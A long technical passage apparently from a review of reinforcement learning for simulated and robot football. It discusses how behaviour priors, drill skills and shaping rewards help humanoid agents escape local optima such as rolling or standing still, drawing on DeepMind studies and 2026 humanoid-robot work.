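Population-based training offers much less protection against local optima, because it can only spread behaviour that at least one player has already learned. If all 16 players roll, it will favour the best roller. It could even make matters worse, because a player that learns to roll early may beat players still learning to run, and copies of its network could then replace theirs. Because players copy each other, a population of 16 counts as one run of the experiment, not 16 independent attempts.

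Liu and colleagues trained the drill experts the same way, but scored each one on its drill instead of on matches. All three sets of experts quickly learned to follow a target and to shoot, and did both about equally well. Dribbling and kicking to a target took longer to learn, and results varied somewhat between sets. The shooting drill's three-touch limit was stricter than it sounds, because a single kick usually involves contact over two or three steps.

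### How the players developed

Training with all the components took 80 billion steps, or about 76 years of simulated time. It ran for six weeks on a 16-core machine for learning, 128 servers for the players' networks, and 4,096 processors for simulating the matches.

The players learned to move well very early in training. After six hours they could get up from 80% of their falls, and after ten hours they were upright 75% of the time. Running speed and possession of the ball rose quickly during the first 24 hours (about 1.5 billion steps).

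At this stage, the players mostly ignored each other. To measure this, Liu and colleagues moved one object to a random place on the pitch and calculated the KL divergence between a player's policy before and after the change. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. Both players on a team often crowded around the ball.

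Teamwork developed later. By the end of training, moving the ball changed the policy less than 5 times as much as moving the teammate, and less than 10 times as much as moving an opponent. When a team had a player within 2 metres of the ball, the other player stayed further away more than 85% of the time. About 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those passes were longer than 10 metres. Players received no reward for passing or keeping apart, so these habits presumably developed because they helped players win.

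After about two weeks, the best player comfortably beat all of Liu and colleagues' fixed test opponents, and it then kept improving, but more slowly. The player in their videos trained in two stages of 40 billion steps each. In the second stage, they added the best player from the first as a prior alongside those from the four drills, so a behaviour prior can come from the full task as well as from a simpler one.

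### Removing and adding ingredients

Liu and colleagues trained three populations of 16 players with each of the four versions of their method. All four used the same motor module, and the three with drill priors used the same three sets of priors. Differences between those three therefore can't come from one of them having better drill experts.

Liu and colleagues tested the players against 13 fixed opponents of varying ability, the weakest of which moved at random. The players never trained against these opponents. At regular intervals, each player played 64 test matches and received an Elo rating, a score that rises with each win, and by more when the opponent is stronger. In the standard Elo system, a player rated 200 points above its opponent is expected to win about 76% of the available points. The researchers reported the ratings of the top three players in each population.

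Three of the versions form an incomplete two-by-two comparison.

| | Dense shaping rewards | Rewards for goals only |
|---|---|---|
| **Drill priors** | Best results in all three runs | Scored goals, but moved slowly and couldn't get up |
| **No drill priors** | Rolled in two runs, dived on the ball in one | Not tested |

The standard method, with both drill priors and dense shaping, reached similarly high ratings in all three runs.

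Players with drill priors but no dense shaping did very badly in all three runs. They learned to score, but stayed down if they fell. They generally moved slowly, which Liu and colleagues suggest may have been a way to avoid falling.

The drill priors probably gave these players little help with getting up, because a trained expert seldom falls and so its recordings would contain few examples. A reward for goals also gives a fallen player little reason to get up, since any goal it might score is a long way off. With the reward for velocity to the ball, the player starts earning again almost as soon as it moves towards the ball. It could also earn that reward by rolling, but the drill priors penalise rolling. Shaping and the priors may therefore work together to get a fallen player moving on its feet.

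Players with dense shaping but no drill priors also did badly, and their ratings varied much more between runs. Liu and colleagues describe rolling as easier to learn than moving upright. The players that dived on the ball had learned to run without drill priors, so the priors are not strictly necessary for running, although they may make it much more likely.

The fourth version kept the drill priors and the two dense rewards, and added two rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out so that the team controlled more of the pitch. These players did well, but generally worse than those trained with the standard method. They were about as good at running, getting up and controlling the ball, but the ball's average velocity towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower.

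Liu and colleagues think the extra rewards conflicted with the others. For instance, a reward for kicking towards a teammate can discourage a player from shooting. Population-based training could have recovered the standard method by reducing the weights of the new rewards to almost nothing. It apparently didn't, perhaps because it now had to tune 17 settings with only 16 players in each population.

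The 30% figure comes from comparing the best players of each version over 300 test matches. Its margins of error cover differences between those matches but not between training runs, so part of the gap could be luck in training. Still, adding more shaping rewards did not improve the players, even though they rewarded things that good teams do.

### Movement around a kick

The drill priors affect only training. During a match, the football policy alone chooses every code for the motor module. *PhysicsFC* (2025), a later system for controlling a simulated footballer, instead has separate policies for individual skills and must manage the transitions between them.

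As the previous section showed, the trained players' policies moved away from the follow drill and closer to the three ball drills around a kick. Liu and colleagues also examined one passage of play in detail, in which a player kicked the ball from deep in its own half, ran after it, and scored with a second kick. Just before each kick, the player's policy moved away from the follow drill and closer to the shooting drill.

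The players' critic predicts each of the four rewards separately, so Liu and colleagues could also see which rewards the player expected during this passage of play. Most of its expected return came from velocity to the ball. At the first kick, the ball's velocity towards the goal also made up a significant share. At the second kick, scoring did too, and its share rose further once the shot was on target. The dense rewards therefore still made up much of the return a trained player was learning from, long after it had learned to score.

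The priors may not have caused the shift towards the ball drills, since any competent kick might resemble those drills. Liu and colleagues did not report the same measurement for players trained without drill priors, and no player learned to kick properly in any of those three runs. The comparison would therefore need more runs or a different way of teaching players to kick.

### How far the results support drill priors

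It seems clear that the players without drill priors were stuck in local optima. Even the best of them moved significantly more slowly than players with drill priors, and sent the ball towards the goal significantly more slowly. Both measures are closely related to the dense rewards, so an upright player from the standard method would probably have scored higher than they did on the rewards they were trained to maximise. This is roughly the test suggested earlier, of scoring a policy that already moves well on the same reward. It isn't exact, because population-based training could give each population different reward weights.

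That tuning also makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because each population could adapt its reward weights to the components it had. The versions without the priors did not have to use weights that suited the standard method. But the result with the teamwork rewards suggests that the tuning was far from perfect, so better weights might have helped some of the weaker versions.

#### Three runs per version

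All three runs without drill priors produced degenerate movement, while none of the three with the standard method did. If the priors made no difference and three of these six runs would have failed anyway, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three failures fell in the group without priors. The teamwork version also used drill priors and dense shaping. If all three of its runs produced sound movement, as its results suggest, the chance across all nine runs drops to one in 84. This is reasonably good evidence that the priors had some effect.

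The size of the effect is much less certain. A method that fails in only 37% of runs would still fail three times in a row about one time in 20, and one that fails in 63% of runs would succeed three times in a row equally often. Two runs with rolling and one with diving are also too few to show which failure is more common.

#### The missing version

Liu and colleagues did not train any players that lacked both drill priors and dense shaping, so their experiment doesn't show how much the priors add when rewards are sparse. They conclude from the version with drill priors and rewards only for goals that the priors make it possible to learn from sparse rewards alone. That may be right, but the motor module might have been enough for players to score occasionally without the priors.

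Without it, the experiment also can't show whether the two ingredients reinforce each other. Removing either one from the full method made performance much worse, which could mean each makes the other more effective or each solves a different problem.

#### The motor module

Every version in the experiment had the motor module, so the results show that the module alone doesn't prevent rolling or diving, but not whether players need it. *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, DeepMind's blog post about the football study and related work, describes an earlier agent that learned to get through obstacle courses with unnatural movements that would be impractical for a robot. DeepMind presents the module as a solution to this problem. But obstacle courses are a different task, so the earlier agent's behaviour can't show how footballers with drill priors and no module would move.

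Removing the module would also change the drill priors, because they give probabilities for codes, not joint positions. The drill experts would have to learn to run by controlling 56 joints directly, and might well fail. If the football players then performed poorly, it could be because they needed the module themselves, or only because the drill experts needed it.

#### Extra practice

Players with drill priors benefited from more total training. The four drill experts were trained for a combined 17.5 billion steps, equal to about 22% of the 80 billion steps of football training.

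The standard players could get up from most falls after six hours of training, or roughly 0.4 billion steps. The players without priors were still moving badly at the end of their training, and an extra 17.5 billion steps of the same experience probably wouldn't have changed that.

The kind of practice may matter more than the amount. Like the players that ended up rolling, the drill experts had the motor module and shaping rewards but no drill priors. Yet they evidently learned to run and dribble well enough to teach others, which suggests that the rolling came from learning in the full game rather than from the body or the module.

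The experiment also leaves open whether the players needed priors or only a starting point learned from the drills. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by starting the football players with a drill expert's network and training them without any penalty. If those players had stayed upright, the starting point would have been enough, but if they had forgotten how to dribble and begun to dive on the ball, they would have needed a continuing pull towards the drills.

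#### Four priors at once

The version without drill priors lacked all four of them, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. The follow prior alone may be enough to prevent rolling, because it favours running. But it ignores the ball, so preventing players from diving on the ball would probably require at least one of the priors that take the ball into account. Training four more versions, each without one prior, would test this, but each population takes six weeks to train.

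The same applies to the dense rewards, which Liu and colleagues removed together. The reward for velocity to the ball probably did the most to get fallen players moving again, because the other dense reward depends on the ball, which a player on the ground may be unable to reach.

#### Beyond the simulator

Some of these failures depend on this game's rules, and stricter rules on handling and falling might produce different local optima.

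Liu and colleagues also say that their players are not suitable for direct transfer to a robot, and that the method could not train a robot on real hardware. It needs far too much experience, and a robot that fell as often as these players did during training would soon break.

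## The small-robot football experiment

A second DeepMind football study tested practised skills without a motor module. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a small humanoid robot in simulation to play one-against-one football, then ran the trained policy on real robots without further training. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2024.

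The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorised joints. The pitch is 5 metres long and 4 metres wide. The policy sets a target position for each joint 40 times a second, using readings from the robot's sensors and the positions of the ball and opponent from a motion-capture system. Because the policy commands the joints directly, it has no prior learned from recorded human movement to discourage rolling.

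### Getting up and scoring

Haarnoja and colleagues trained the robot to get up from the ground and to score a goal before training it on the full game. They describe these two skills as the smallest set that worked, and they added no others so that the robot could find its own way of doing everything else.

The OP3 comes with a scripted routine for getting up, which works but is slow and clumsy. Haarnoja and colleagues took three key poses from it for getting up from the front or the back. In training, the robot started on the ground and received a target pose somewhere along the sequence, which changed every 1.5 seconds on average. Its reward depended on how closely its joint angles and body tilt matched the target. It learned the early poses first and the harder ones, closer to standing, later. Once it could reach all of them, setting the last pose as the target made it stand up.

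For the football skill, the robot learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over at once and stayed down. The episode ended if the robot fell, so it couldn't score by rolling, but it also never learned to get up.

Learning to get up took 240 million training steps, the football skill 2 billion, and the full game another 900 million. The total is about 3% of what Liu and colleagues' simulated footballers needed, including their drills. But the robot has far fewer joints, and Liu and colleagues trained 16 players at once.

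### A different prior for each situation

In the full game, an episode ended only when someone scored. The robot started each episode standing, lying on its front or lying on its back, with equal probability. Its opponents were mostly earlier versions of itself, drawn from the first quarter of those saved so far, so they improved during training without catching up too quickly.

The two finished skills served as behaviour priors. Liu and colleagues had combined their drill priors into a mixture and let the players learn which one suited each moment. Haarnoja and colleagues made this choice by hand, with a KL penalty that pulls the new policy towards the football skill when the robot is upright and towards the get-up skill when it isn't. The football skill wasn't trained with the robot on the ground, so it would be a poor prior there.

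When the robot is upright, the new policy π learns to maximise

(1 − λ_f) R(π) − λ_f E[ D(π ‖ π_f) ]

and in all other states it learns to maximise

(1 − λ_g) R(π) − λ_g E[ D(π ‖ π_g) ]

Here R is the expected return in the full game, π_f is the football skill, π_g is the get-up skill, and each λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

A larger λ in this objective also reduces the weight of the return, whereas Liu and colleagues' objective always gives the return its full weight. At λ = 1 the robot only imitates, so it has no incentive to roll or stand still, even if doing so would bring a high reward.

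### How the penalty fades

The weights change during training. For the football skill, the algorithm adjusts λ_f in small steps to reduce

λ_f (Q − Q_f)

where Q is the average return that the critic predicts and Q_f is a threshold chosen by the designers. While the predicted return is below the threshold, the bracket is negative, so a larger λ_f makes the product smaller and the weight climbs towards 1. Once the prediction passes the threshold, the bracket is positive and the weight falls to 0. If the robot later gets worse, the pull towards the skill returns. The get-up skill has its own weight and threshold, which work in the same way.

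A constant penalty would stop the robot from getting much better than the skills it copies. Suppose that the best kick differs from the football skill's kick by a shift of two standard deviations in one joint's target, and that the return drops by the square of the remaining distance to the best kick. A shift of δ standard deviations adds δ²/2 nats to the divergence, so the robot maximises

−(1 − λ)(2 − δ)² − λδ²/2

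The solution is δ = 4(1 − λ)/(2 − λ), where δ is the shift in the robot's kick, measured in standard deviations. The robot stops improving at a shift of 1.33 when λ = 0.5 and at 1.89 when λ = 0.1. It reaches the best kick, a shift of 2, only when λ = 0.

Fading also lets the robot learn what neither skill contains, such as how to go from getting up to walking without a pause. A threshold set too high would prevent this, because the robot would never reach it and would keep imitating, while one set too low would remove the pull before the robot had learned to walk.

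The fading penalty comes from *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, by Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021). They based the threshold on the return from fully imitating the prior, and tested the penalty on three tasks with a simulated humanoid and two with a simulated robot arm. For the humanoid, the prior was a mediocre policy for standing. On all five tasks, agents with an adjustable weight ended up performing better than agents that only imitated, and learned much faster than agents without a prior.

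Constant weights were hard to choose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried them on the humanoid tasks with the kind of weighted sum that Haarnoja and colleagues later used, but none did better than learning from scratch. They attributed this to the different scales of the return and the divergence, and thought that a finer search among small weights would have found better values. An adjustable weight avoids this search, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

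Haarnoja and colleagues' ablations compare the fading penalty with no penalty, but not with a constant one, so they don't show how much the fading contributed on the robot. The trained robot walks in many different ways, but its movements for getting up vary much less, even after the penalty has faded. The researchers think this may be because the penalty steered it towards one particular way of getting up.

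### Training without the skills

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained robots directly in the full game, without either skill. The robots settled on different bad solutions depending on the reward.

| Practised skills | Reward | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | All rewards and penalties | To get up, walk, kick and score |
| No | Goals only | To roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg |
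| No | All except the penalty for lying down | To score without getting up |
| No | All rewards and penalties | To stand still |

A sparse reward was enough for these robots to learn to score, perhaps because the pitch is so small that a robot flailing on the ground will sometimes hit the ball into the goal. The robots that rolled therefore received reward, but they were probably in a degenerate local optimum, since a robot that walks should be able to score sooner. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a goal after 5 seconds is worth about seven times as much as a goal after 10.

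The penalty for lying down was meant to remove this solution. It subtracted 0.5 from the reward at every step the robot spent on the ground and cancelled any positive reward, so a goal scored from the ground earned nothing. With the penalty, the robots stopped rolling but didn't learn to walk or score.

The two versions of the study differ on how badly these robots did. In the 2023 preprint, robots that started an episode upright stayed standing, while robots that started on the ground flailed and couldn't get up. In the published version, which used five random seeds, the robots learned to get up but then stood still.

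As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the versions with practised skills had more training in total. In this experiment, practising the skills took up about 70% of the full method's training steps.

Another ablation kept the skills but removed self-play, in which a policy trains against earlier versions of itself. Robots that trained against only the untrained opponent, only the football skill, or both lost more often to the robot trained with self-play, and the gap widened as training went on. Self-play seems to have helped mostly with tactics, because all of these robots had already learned to move.

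### Why standing still can pay

The reward weights help explain why an agent would stand still even though a goal is worth 1,000. All of them apply at every step, except for those on goals.

| Reward or penalty | Football skill | Full game |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Conceding | 0 | −1,000 |
| Forward speed, per m/s | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball, per m/s | +0.05 | +0.05 |
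| Upright body | Up to +0.015 | Up to +0.02 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | None | −0.5 |
| Moving towards an opponent less than 1 metre away | Up to −1 | Up to −1 |
| Knee torque, per unit | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The following illustration uses these weights but is not Haarnoja and colleagues' own analysis. A robot walking straight towards the ball earns a reward of 0.15 per step for each metre per second of speed. At 40 steps a second, a robot walking at 0.57 metres per second, the trained robot's speed on the real pitch, earns 3.4 per second. A robot walking at 0.2 metres per second, the speed of the OP3's scripted walk, earns 1.2 per second.

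The trained robot takes 0.93 seconds, or about 37 time steps, to get up, so a fall reduces its total reward by about 18.6. It has to walk at full speed for 5.4 seconds to make up for this. A robot that gets up just as fast but walks at 0.2 metres per second needs 15.5 seconds. A robot that is just starting to learn probably walks even more slowly, falls every few seconds and takes much longer to get up.

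The trade-off is far worse for a robot that can't get up. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. The reward for an upright body makes standing still forever worth 2, while walking at 0.2 metres per second without ever falling is worth 5. Lying on the ground forever is worth −50. A robot that tries to walk therefore risks losing 52 to gain 3, and walking becomes the better choice only if its falls are at least 43 seconds apart on average.

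Early in training, the reward for scoring does little to change this. A goal 10 seconds ahead counts for only about 18 after discounting, roughly as much as one short fall. It may count for even less, because the critic can't predict a return above 150. If the critic receives rewards at the scale in the table, it values a goal at 150 at most, which shrinks to about 3 when discounted over 10 seconds. The penalty for approaching an opponent also discourages movement, since one second of walking straight at a nearby opponent can subtract up to 40 from the reward.

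Standing still is not the best policy under these rewards because, by the same arithmetic, the trained robot earns more by walking, even if it never scores, as long as it falls less than once every 5.4 seconds. But a robot that starts with random movements must first go through a long period in which walking loses reward, like the agent in the earlier example that could crawl or walk.

Copying the practised skills gets the robot past this period. By the time the reward starts to affect its training, the robot can already walk and get up quickly, so moving earns more reward than standing still.

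The robot still had to learn the football skill without a prior. Falling mattered much less in that training, because it ended the episode and carried no penalty. A standing robot that fell lost only the reward it would have received for staying upright, a total of 1.5 instead of 52. Splitting the training into two stages let Haarnoja and colleagues penalise lying down harshly in the full game without applying that penalty to a robot that had not yet learned the skill.

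### Removing one shaping reward at a time

Even under those conditions, learning the football skill depended on its shaping rewards. The robot didn't learn the skill at all without the reward for forward speed. When the reward for speed towards the ball was removed instead, the robot learned later but ended up slightly better.

The weights may explain the difference in learning speed. Suppose a beginner walks towards the ball at 0.2 metres per second until it falls, which ends the episode. To earn more than the 1.5 it would get by standing still, it has to stay up for a minimum time that depends on which rewards it receives.

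| Speed rewards | Reward per step while walking | Time it must stay up |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.045 | 1.0 seconds |
| Forward speed only | 0.035 | 1.4 seconds |
| Speed towards the ball only | 0.025 | 2.3 seconds |

A beginner might walk for a second by luck but is much less likely to walk for more than two. The order of the rows matches how well the robots learned the skill, although the example leaves out goals. The two rewards also differ in kind, since the one for forward speed rewards walking in any direction and so lets the robot practise walking before it has learned where to go.

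The final result was slightly better without the reward for speed towards the ball, as can happen with shaping that isn't potential-based. To score, a robot often has to walk around the ball until it faces the goal, but this reward favours heading straight for the ball. Any such effect would be small, since this reward is tiny compared with the reward for a goal.

### Results on the real robot

Haarnoja and colleagues added two of the rewards in the table because the real robot was getting damaged and falling over. Hard kicks and fast walking broke the gears in its knees, so they added the penalty for knee torque. The robot also tended to lean forward as it walked, which made it faster in simulation but caused the real robot to fall, so they added a reward for staying upright.

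They also varied the simulation so that the policy would not depend on its exact details. From one episode to the next, they changed the friction of the floor, attached up to half a kilogram of extra weight to the robot's body, and delayed the sensor readings by 10 to 50 milliseconds. Every few seconds, they gave the simulated robot a random push.

On the real pitch, the trained robot was much faster than the OP3's scripted movements.

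| Measure | Scripted | Trained, real robot | Trained, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Turning speed (rad/s) | 0.71 | 2.85 | 3.19 |
| Time to get up (seconds) | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Ball speed from a standing kick (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.12 |

The robot took well under half as long to get up as the routine that had supplied its key poses, so the poses guided its learning without limiting its speed. It also found its own techniques, such as turning by spinning on the corner of one foot. The speed came with some loss of stability, since the robot fell in 3 of 13 turning trials but stayed upright in all 10 trials of the scripted turn.

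In another test, the robot started face down and had 10 seconds to get up and score against an opponent that didn't move. It scored in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch (58%) and in 35 of 50 in simulation (70%). With so few attempts, a gap of this size could be chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so when it missed, it was because of poor aim.

The same two-stage training worked when the robot had to find the ball with its own camera. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) kept the rewards unchanged and replaced the motion-capture data with camera images of 40 by 30 pixels. The robot learned to look around for the ball although no reward mentioned looking. It walked about as fast as a robot that received exact positions, and scored slightly more often in simulation (86% against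 82%). On the real pitch it scored in only 40% of 20 attempts, compared with 58% for the robot with exact positions. The practised skills were not enough in this harder setting, so the researchers also had to reuse data from earlier training runs. The robot needed one round of reused data before it learned to score at all.

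## When a prior helps and when it restricts the agent

Haarnoja and colleagues' small robot learned football without recorded human movement. Full-size humanoid robots can weigh ten times as much, and many of the teams that taught them football in 2026 relied on recordings. Several of these teams also trained the same simulated robot with a different kind of prior or none at all. Their comparisons show that a prior can make a skill learnable, make no difference, or hinder the agent.

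### Four football skills on one robot

Shao and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 to follow movement commands, kick, dribble and trap a pass. In their method, which follows PULSE, the policy corrects a suggested code. They also start 30% of training episodes from a state where another skill ended, so the robot learns to switch between skills.

They compared this with AMP, ASE, LATENT (a robot tennis method that also uses learned codes), and plain reinforcement learning with the same task rewards but no human movement. The table shows how often each method succeeded in 2,500 test episodes per skill.

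| Method | Moving | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 99.96% | 93.96% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| AMP | 99.96% | 87.48% | 46.36% | 23.08% |
| ASE | 58.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.24% |
| LATENT | 100.00% | 91.00% | 85.24% | 85.92% |
| Full method | 100.00% | 97.04% | 89.88% | 83.08% |
| Full method without the suggested code | 100.00% | 94.40% | 89.48% | 94.00% |
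| Full method without starts from other skills | 100.00% | 95.80% | 87.76% | 98.12% |

Plain reinforcement learning did well at three skills but never dribbled. The ball's speed differed from the commanded speed by 99.81% on average, so the ball probably hardly moved. ASE also never dribbled and had almost the same error. The plain agent followed nearly every movement command, so it could walk, and its problem was different from that of the simulated footballers that rolled. Shao and colleagues don't describe what it did instead of dribbling, but it probably stood near the ball or walked without it.

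The reward formula suggests a reason, although Shao and colleagues don't discuss it. The largest dribbling reward depends on the ball's velocity. If the robot has the ball under control and the ball rolls in the right direction at a fraction f of the commanded speed, the reward per step is about

8 exp(−11(1 − f)²)

The robot earns 8 when the ball moves at the full commanded speed, 0.51 at half that speed, and only 0.016 at a quarter. A second reward gives up to 2 per step for having the ball 40 centimetres in front of the robot, which it can earn by standing still. If it nudges the ball 20 centimetres further away, it loses about 1.3 per step until it catches up, and gains almost nothing from the ball's slow roll. The robot's first touches early in training therefore lower its reward, even though the reward is dense.

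This problem is less severe in kicking and trapping, because their rewards include terms for bringing a foot close to the ball before the first contact. In trapping, the ball also rolls towards the robot, so an untrained robot will sometimes touch it by accident.

The decoder, which Shao and colleagues distilled from human football movements, probably made dribbling learnable, raising success from 0% to 89.88%. When they kept the decoder but removed the suggested code and had the policy choose the whole code, dribbling still succeeded 89.48% of the time, a difference well within chance. The decoder perhaps helps because random codes produce steps that push the ball along at a useful speed. A fixed module trained on human movement isn't always enough, though, since ASE has one too.

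The suggested code made more difference when Shao and colleagues tested kicking under four conditions, with 1,000 episodes each.

| Condition | With the suggested code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Still ball, near | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Still ball, further away | 87.0% | 76.5% |
| Ball rolling towards the robot | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Target at a wide angle | 83.9% | 88.2% |

The prior's suggestion helped when the robot had to walk up to a still ball but hurt when the ball came to the robot. The prior network receives information only about the robot's own body, so it can't take an approaching ball into account. The policy can correct the suggestion, but it has to learn a larger correction when the suggestion is unsuitable.

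In trapping, the full method tends to block fast passes with an outstretched leg, and the ball then bounces too far away to count as trapped. Removing the suggested code raised the success rate from 83.08% to 94.00%, but removing the starts from other skills while keeping the code raised it to 98.12%. Over-restriction by the code therefore can't be the only cause, and the problem may come from combining the code with those starts. Shao and colleagues give no spread between training runs, so luck in training may also have contributed.

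### How hard the first success is without a prior

Shao and colleagues' plain agent kicked nearly as well as the agent trained with their full method. Two other teams trained plain agents to kick with a simulated G1 and got much worse results.

The first version of *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) compared four ways of training a robot to shoot. Two of them rewarded the robot for tracking the movements in recordings of 13 human kicks. The table shows the share of kicks that ended in a goal, with 50 trials from each ball position.

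| Training | Still ball | Rolling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 23.5% |
| AMP | 46.8% | 35.5% |
| Tracking and shooting rewards together | 78.1% | 54.3% |
| Tracking first, then shooting rewards too | 91.3% | 71.9% |

Plain reinforcement learning did even worse in *RoboNaldo* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where the robot never touched the stationary ball and fell in every episode. With AMP, the robot touched the ball in 38.6% of episodes and got it within a metre of the target in 3.3%.

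Differences in the rewards are a more likely reason that one plain agent kicks reliably and another never reaches the ball, since the three studies' different definitions of success can't explain it. Shao and colleagues reward the robot for getting behind the ball, bringing a foot to it and facing the right way, so their plain agent can learn to kick in stages. How much a prior adds therefore depends on how well the agent could learn from the other rewards, and "plain reinforcement learning" is not a fixed standard of comparison.

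Zhong and colleagues trained their robot in three stages. It first learned to copy one human kick with no ball present, then to kick still balls at a target, and finally to kick moving balls. When they skipped the first stage, the robot stayed upright in only 1.2% of episodes and shot within a metre of the target in 0.3%. With the first two stages, it always stayed upright and its success rate was 65.5%.

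A prior can itself trap an agent in a local optimum. In the first stage of Zhong and colleagues' method, a robot learns to copy a recorded kick. After this stage alone, it stayed upright in 99.9% of episodes but touched the ball in only 27.9%. When they went straight from this stage to moving balls, the success rate was 6.4%, compared with 63.3% for the full method. They describe the result as a poor local optimum in which the robot only tracks the recorded movement. An agent that copies the kick perfectly collects the tracking reward whether or not its foot meets the ball, and changing the kick lowers that reward before it produces a good shot.

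This may also explain why Kong and colleagues got better results by introducing the shooting rewards later. Both of their versions with tracking used recorded kicks, but the agent given shooting rewards from the start had to learn to balance, kick and aim at the same time. The other agent could already kick when it began to aim, so a small change to its movement was more likely to send the ball somewhere useful.

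### Whether the prior contains the right movements

Priors may suit some movements better than others. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, taught five gaits to a 12-joint pair of robotic legs. They used AMP for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running and jumping. They argue that AMP helps with steady, repetitive gaits, where the recordings resemble the desired movement, but would penalise the robot for running and jumping, which need larger and faster movements than the recordings contain. They advise designers to weaken or remove the prior for such gaits.

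All five gaits worked on the real robot, with estimated success rates of 83% to 97%, but this is weak evidence for using AMP selectively. Wu and colleagues state that doing so works better than using AMP for every gait, yet they show no results for running or jumping with AMP. Their main comparison is between goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, which are different tasks. They say only that a strong prior would probably turn running into something closer to a fast walk.

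The runner and jumper still had guidance, because Wu and colleagues gave every gait a hand-designed reference for the joints to follow. The jumping reference specified a squat, take-off, flight, landing and return to standing. The experiment therefore shows only that running and jumping didn't need AMP in addition to these references, not that dynamic movements are best learned without a prior.

Whether the recordings match the task probably matters more than whether the movement is dynamic. A powerful kick is highly dynamic, yet Zhong and colleagues' robot learned one from a single recording of a kick, with an average peak ball speed of 14.8 metres per second in simulation. AMP would presumably guide jumping poorly with recordings of walking, but it might work well with recordings of jumps.

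Even suitable recordings can give poor guidance if the prior ignores the situation. With AMP, an agent that should be sprinting to a distant target can earn the full style reward by strolling. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, address this by giving each recording a weight that depends on the current task. A network learns which movements suit which situations from moments when the agent did better than its critic expected. A recording's weight is proportional to

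exp(αR)

where R is its relevance to the situation, between −1 and 1, and α sets how selective the prior is. If α is 2, a recording with a relevance of 0.5 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a relevance of −0.5.

With these weights, AMP achieved higher returns on all five of Mo and colleagues' simulated tasks, including dribbling, and learned faster on four of them. AMP used the same recordings with and without the weights, so the gain came from using each recording in the right situations.

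Better recordings may not fix AMP's mode collapse, which *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) also criticises. Mode collapse could explain why Shao and colleagues' AMP agent trapped only 23.08% of passes, far fewer than the plain agent. Trapping a pass needs a precise, well-timed movement, and the agent can earn style reward with more ordinary movements.

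### How strong the pull is and where it applies

With AMP, the weights of the task and style rewards determine how much an agent loses by moving in an unfamiliar way. At AMP's original equal weights, an agent gained from giving up the whole style reward only if doing so raised the task reward by more than 1 per step. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, which lowers this threshold to 0.11. Wu and colleagues' settings give a threshold of about 0.26 for goose-stepping, where they wanted a distinctive straight-legged style, and 0.075 for walking. These thresholds aren't fully comparable because task rewards differ in size between studies.

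Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, measured the effect of strengthening the pull. They first taught a simulated G1 to walk in any direction on command, then to kick by tracking recordings of humans. They normally switched off the tracking rewards while the robot was walking, but in one experiment they left them on at a tenth or half of their usual weight. The table shows the average error in following commands.

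| Weight of tracking while walking | Forward (m/s) | Backward (m/s) | Sideways (m/s) | Turning (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

All four errors grew with the weight. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a prior can restrict an agent, because only the weight changed. But it comes from one kick and one training run per setting, and the prior was plainly unsuitable, since a recording of a kick contains little information about walking backwards.

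During the kick itself, the same robots needed a strong tracking reward. In the five kicks with detailed training records, tracking provided 76% to 85% of the positive reward and shooting only 10% to 15%. When Syarubany and colleagues made the shooting rewards several times larger in an earlier set-up, the robots could no longer stay upright in a second simulator. The researchers accepted weaker shots to keep the robots balanced. Their best forward kick sent the ball at 3.7 metres per second, about a quarter of the speed in Zhong and colleagues' study.

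A designer can also loosen the prior only where it conflicts with the task, as Zhong and colleagues did for moving balls. Their tracking rewards begin to shrink when the ball is within a metre of the robot and reach their minimum at 35 centimetres. At that distance, the reward for matching the recorded foot speed has only 5% of its usual weight, so the robot can place its foot where the ball is. The reward for matching the body's orientation keeps 60%, which helps the robot stay balanced. Zhong and colleagues leave testing these settings to future work, so it is unclear how much the loosening contributes.

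Kong and colleagues made a simpler change when they began to vary the ball's position. They stopped rewarding the robot for matching the person's recorded position but kept rewarding it for moving like that person. Haarnoja and colleagues instead used a fading penalty, which loosens a prior over the course of training.

### Looking human and performing well

A robot can move like a person and still do the task badly. In the revised version of their study, Kong and colleagues had an AI model rate how human the robot's movements looked. The version with the highest rating, 8.5, had no rewards for approaching the ball or striking it towards the goal, and it scored goals in only 3.96% of attempts. Its training still encouraged it to reproduce the recorded kicks, but did little to make it adapt them to the ball's position.

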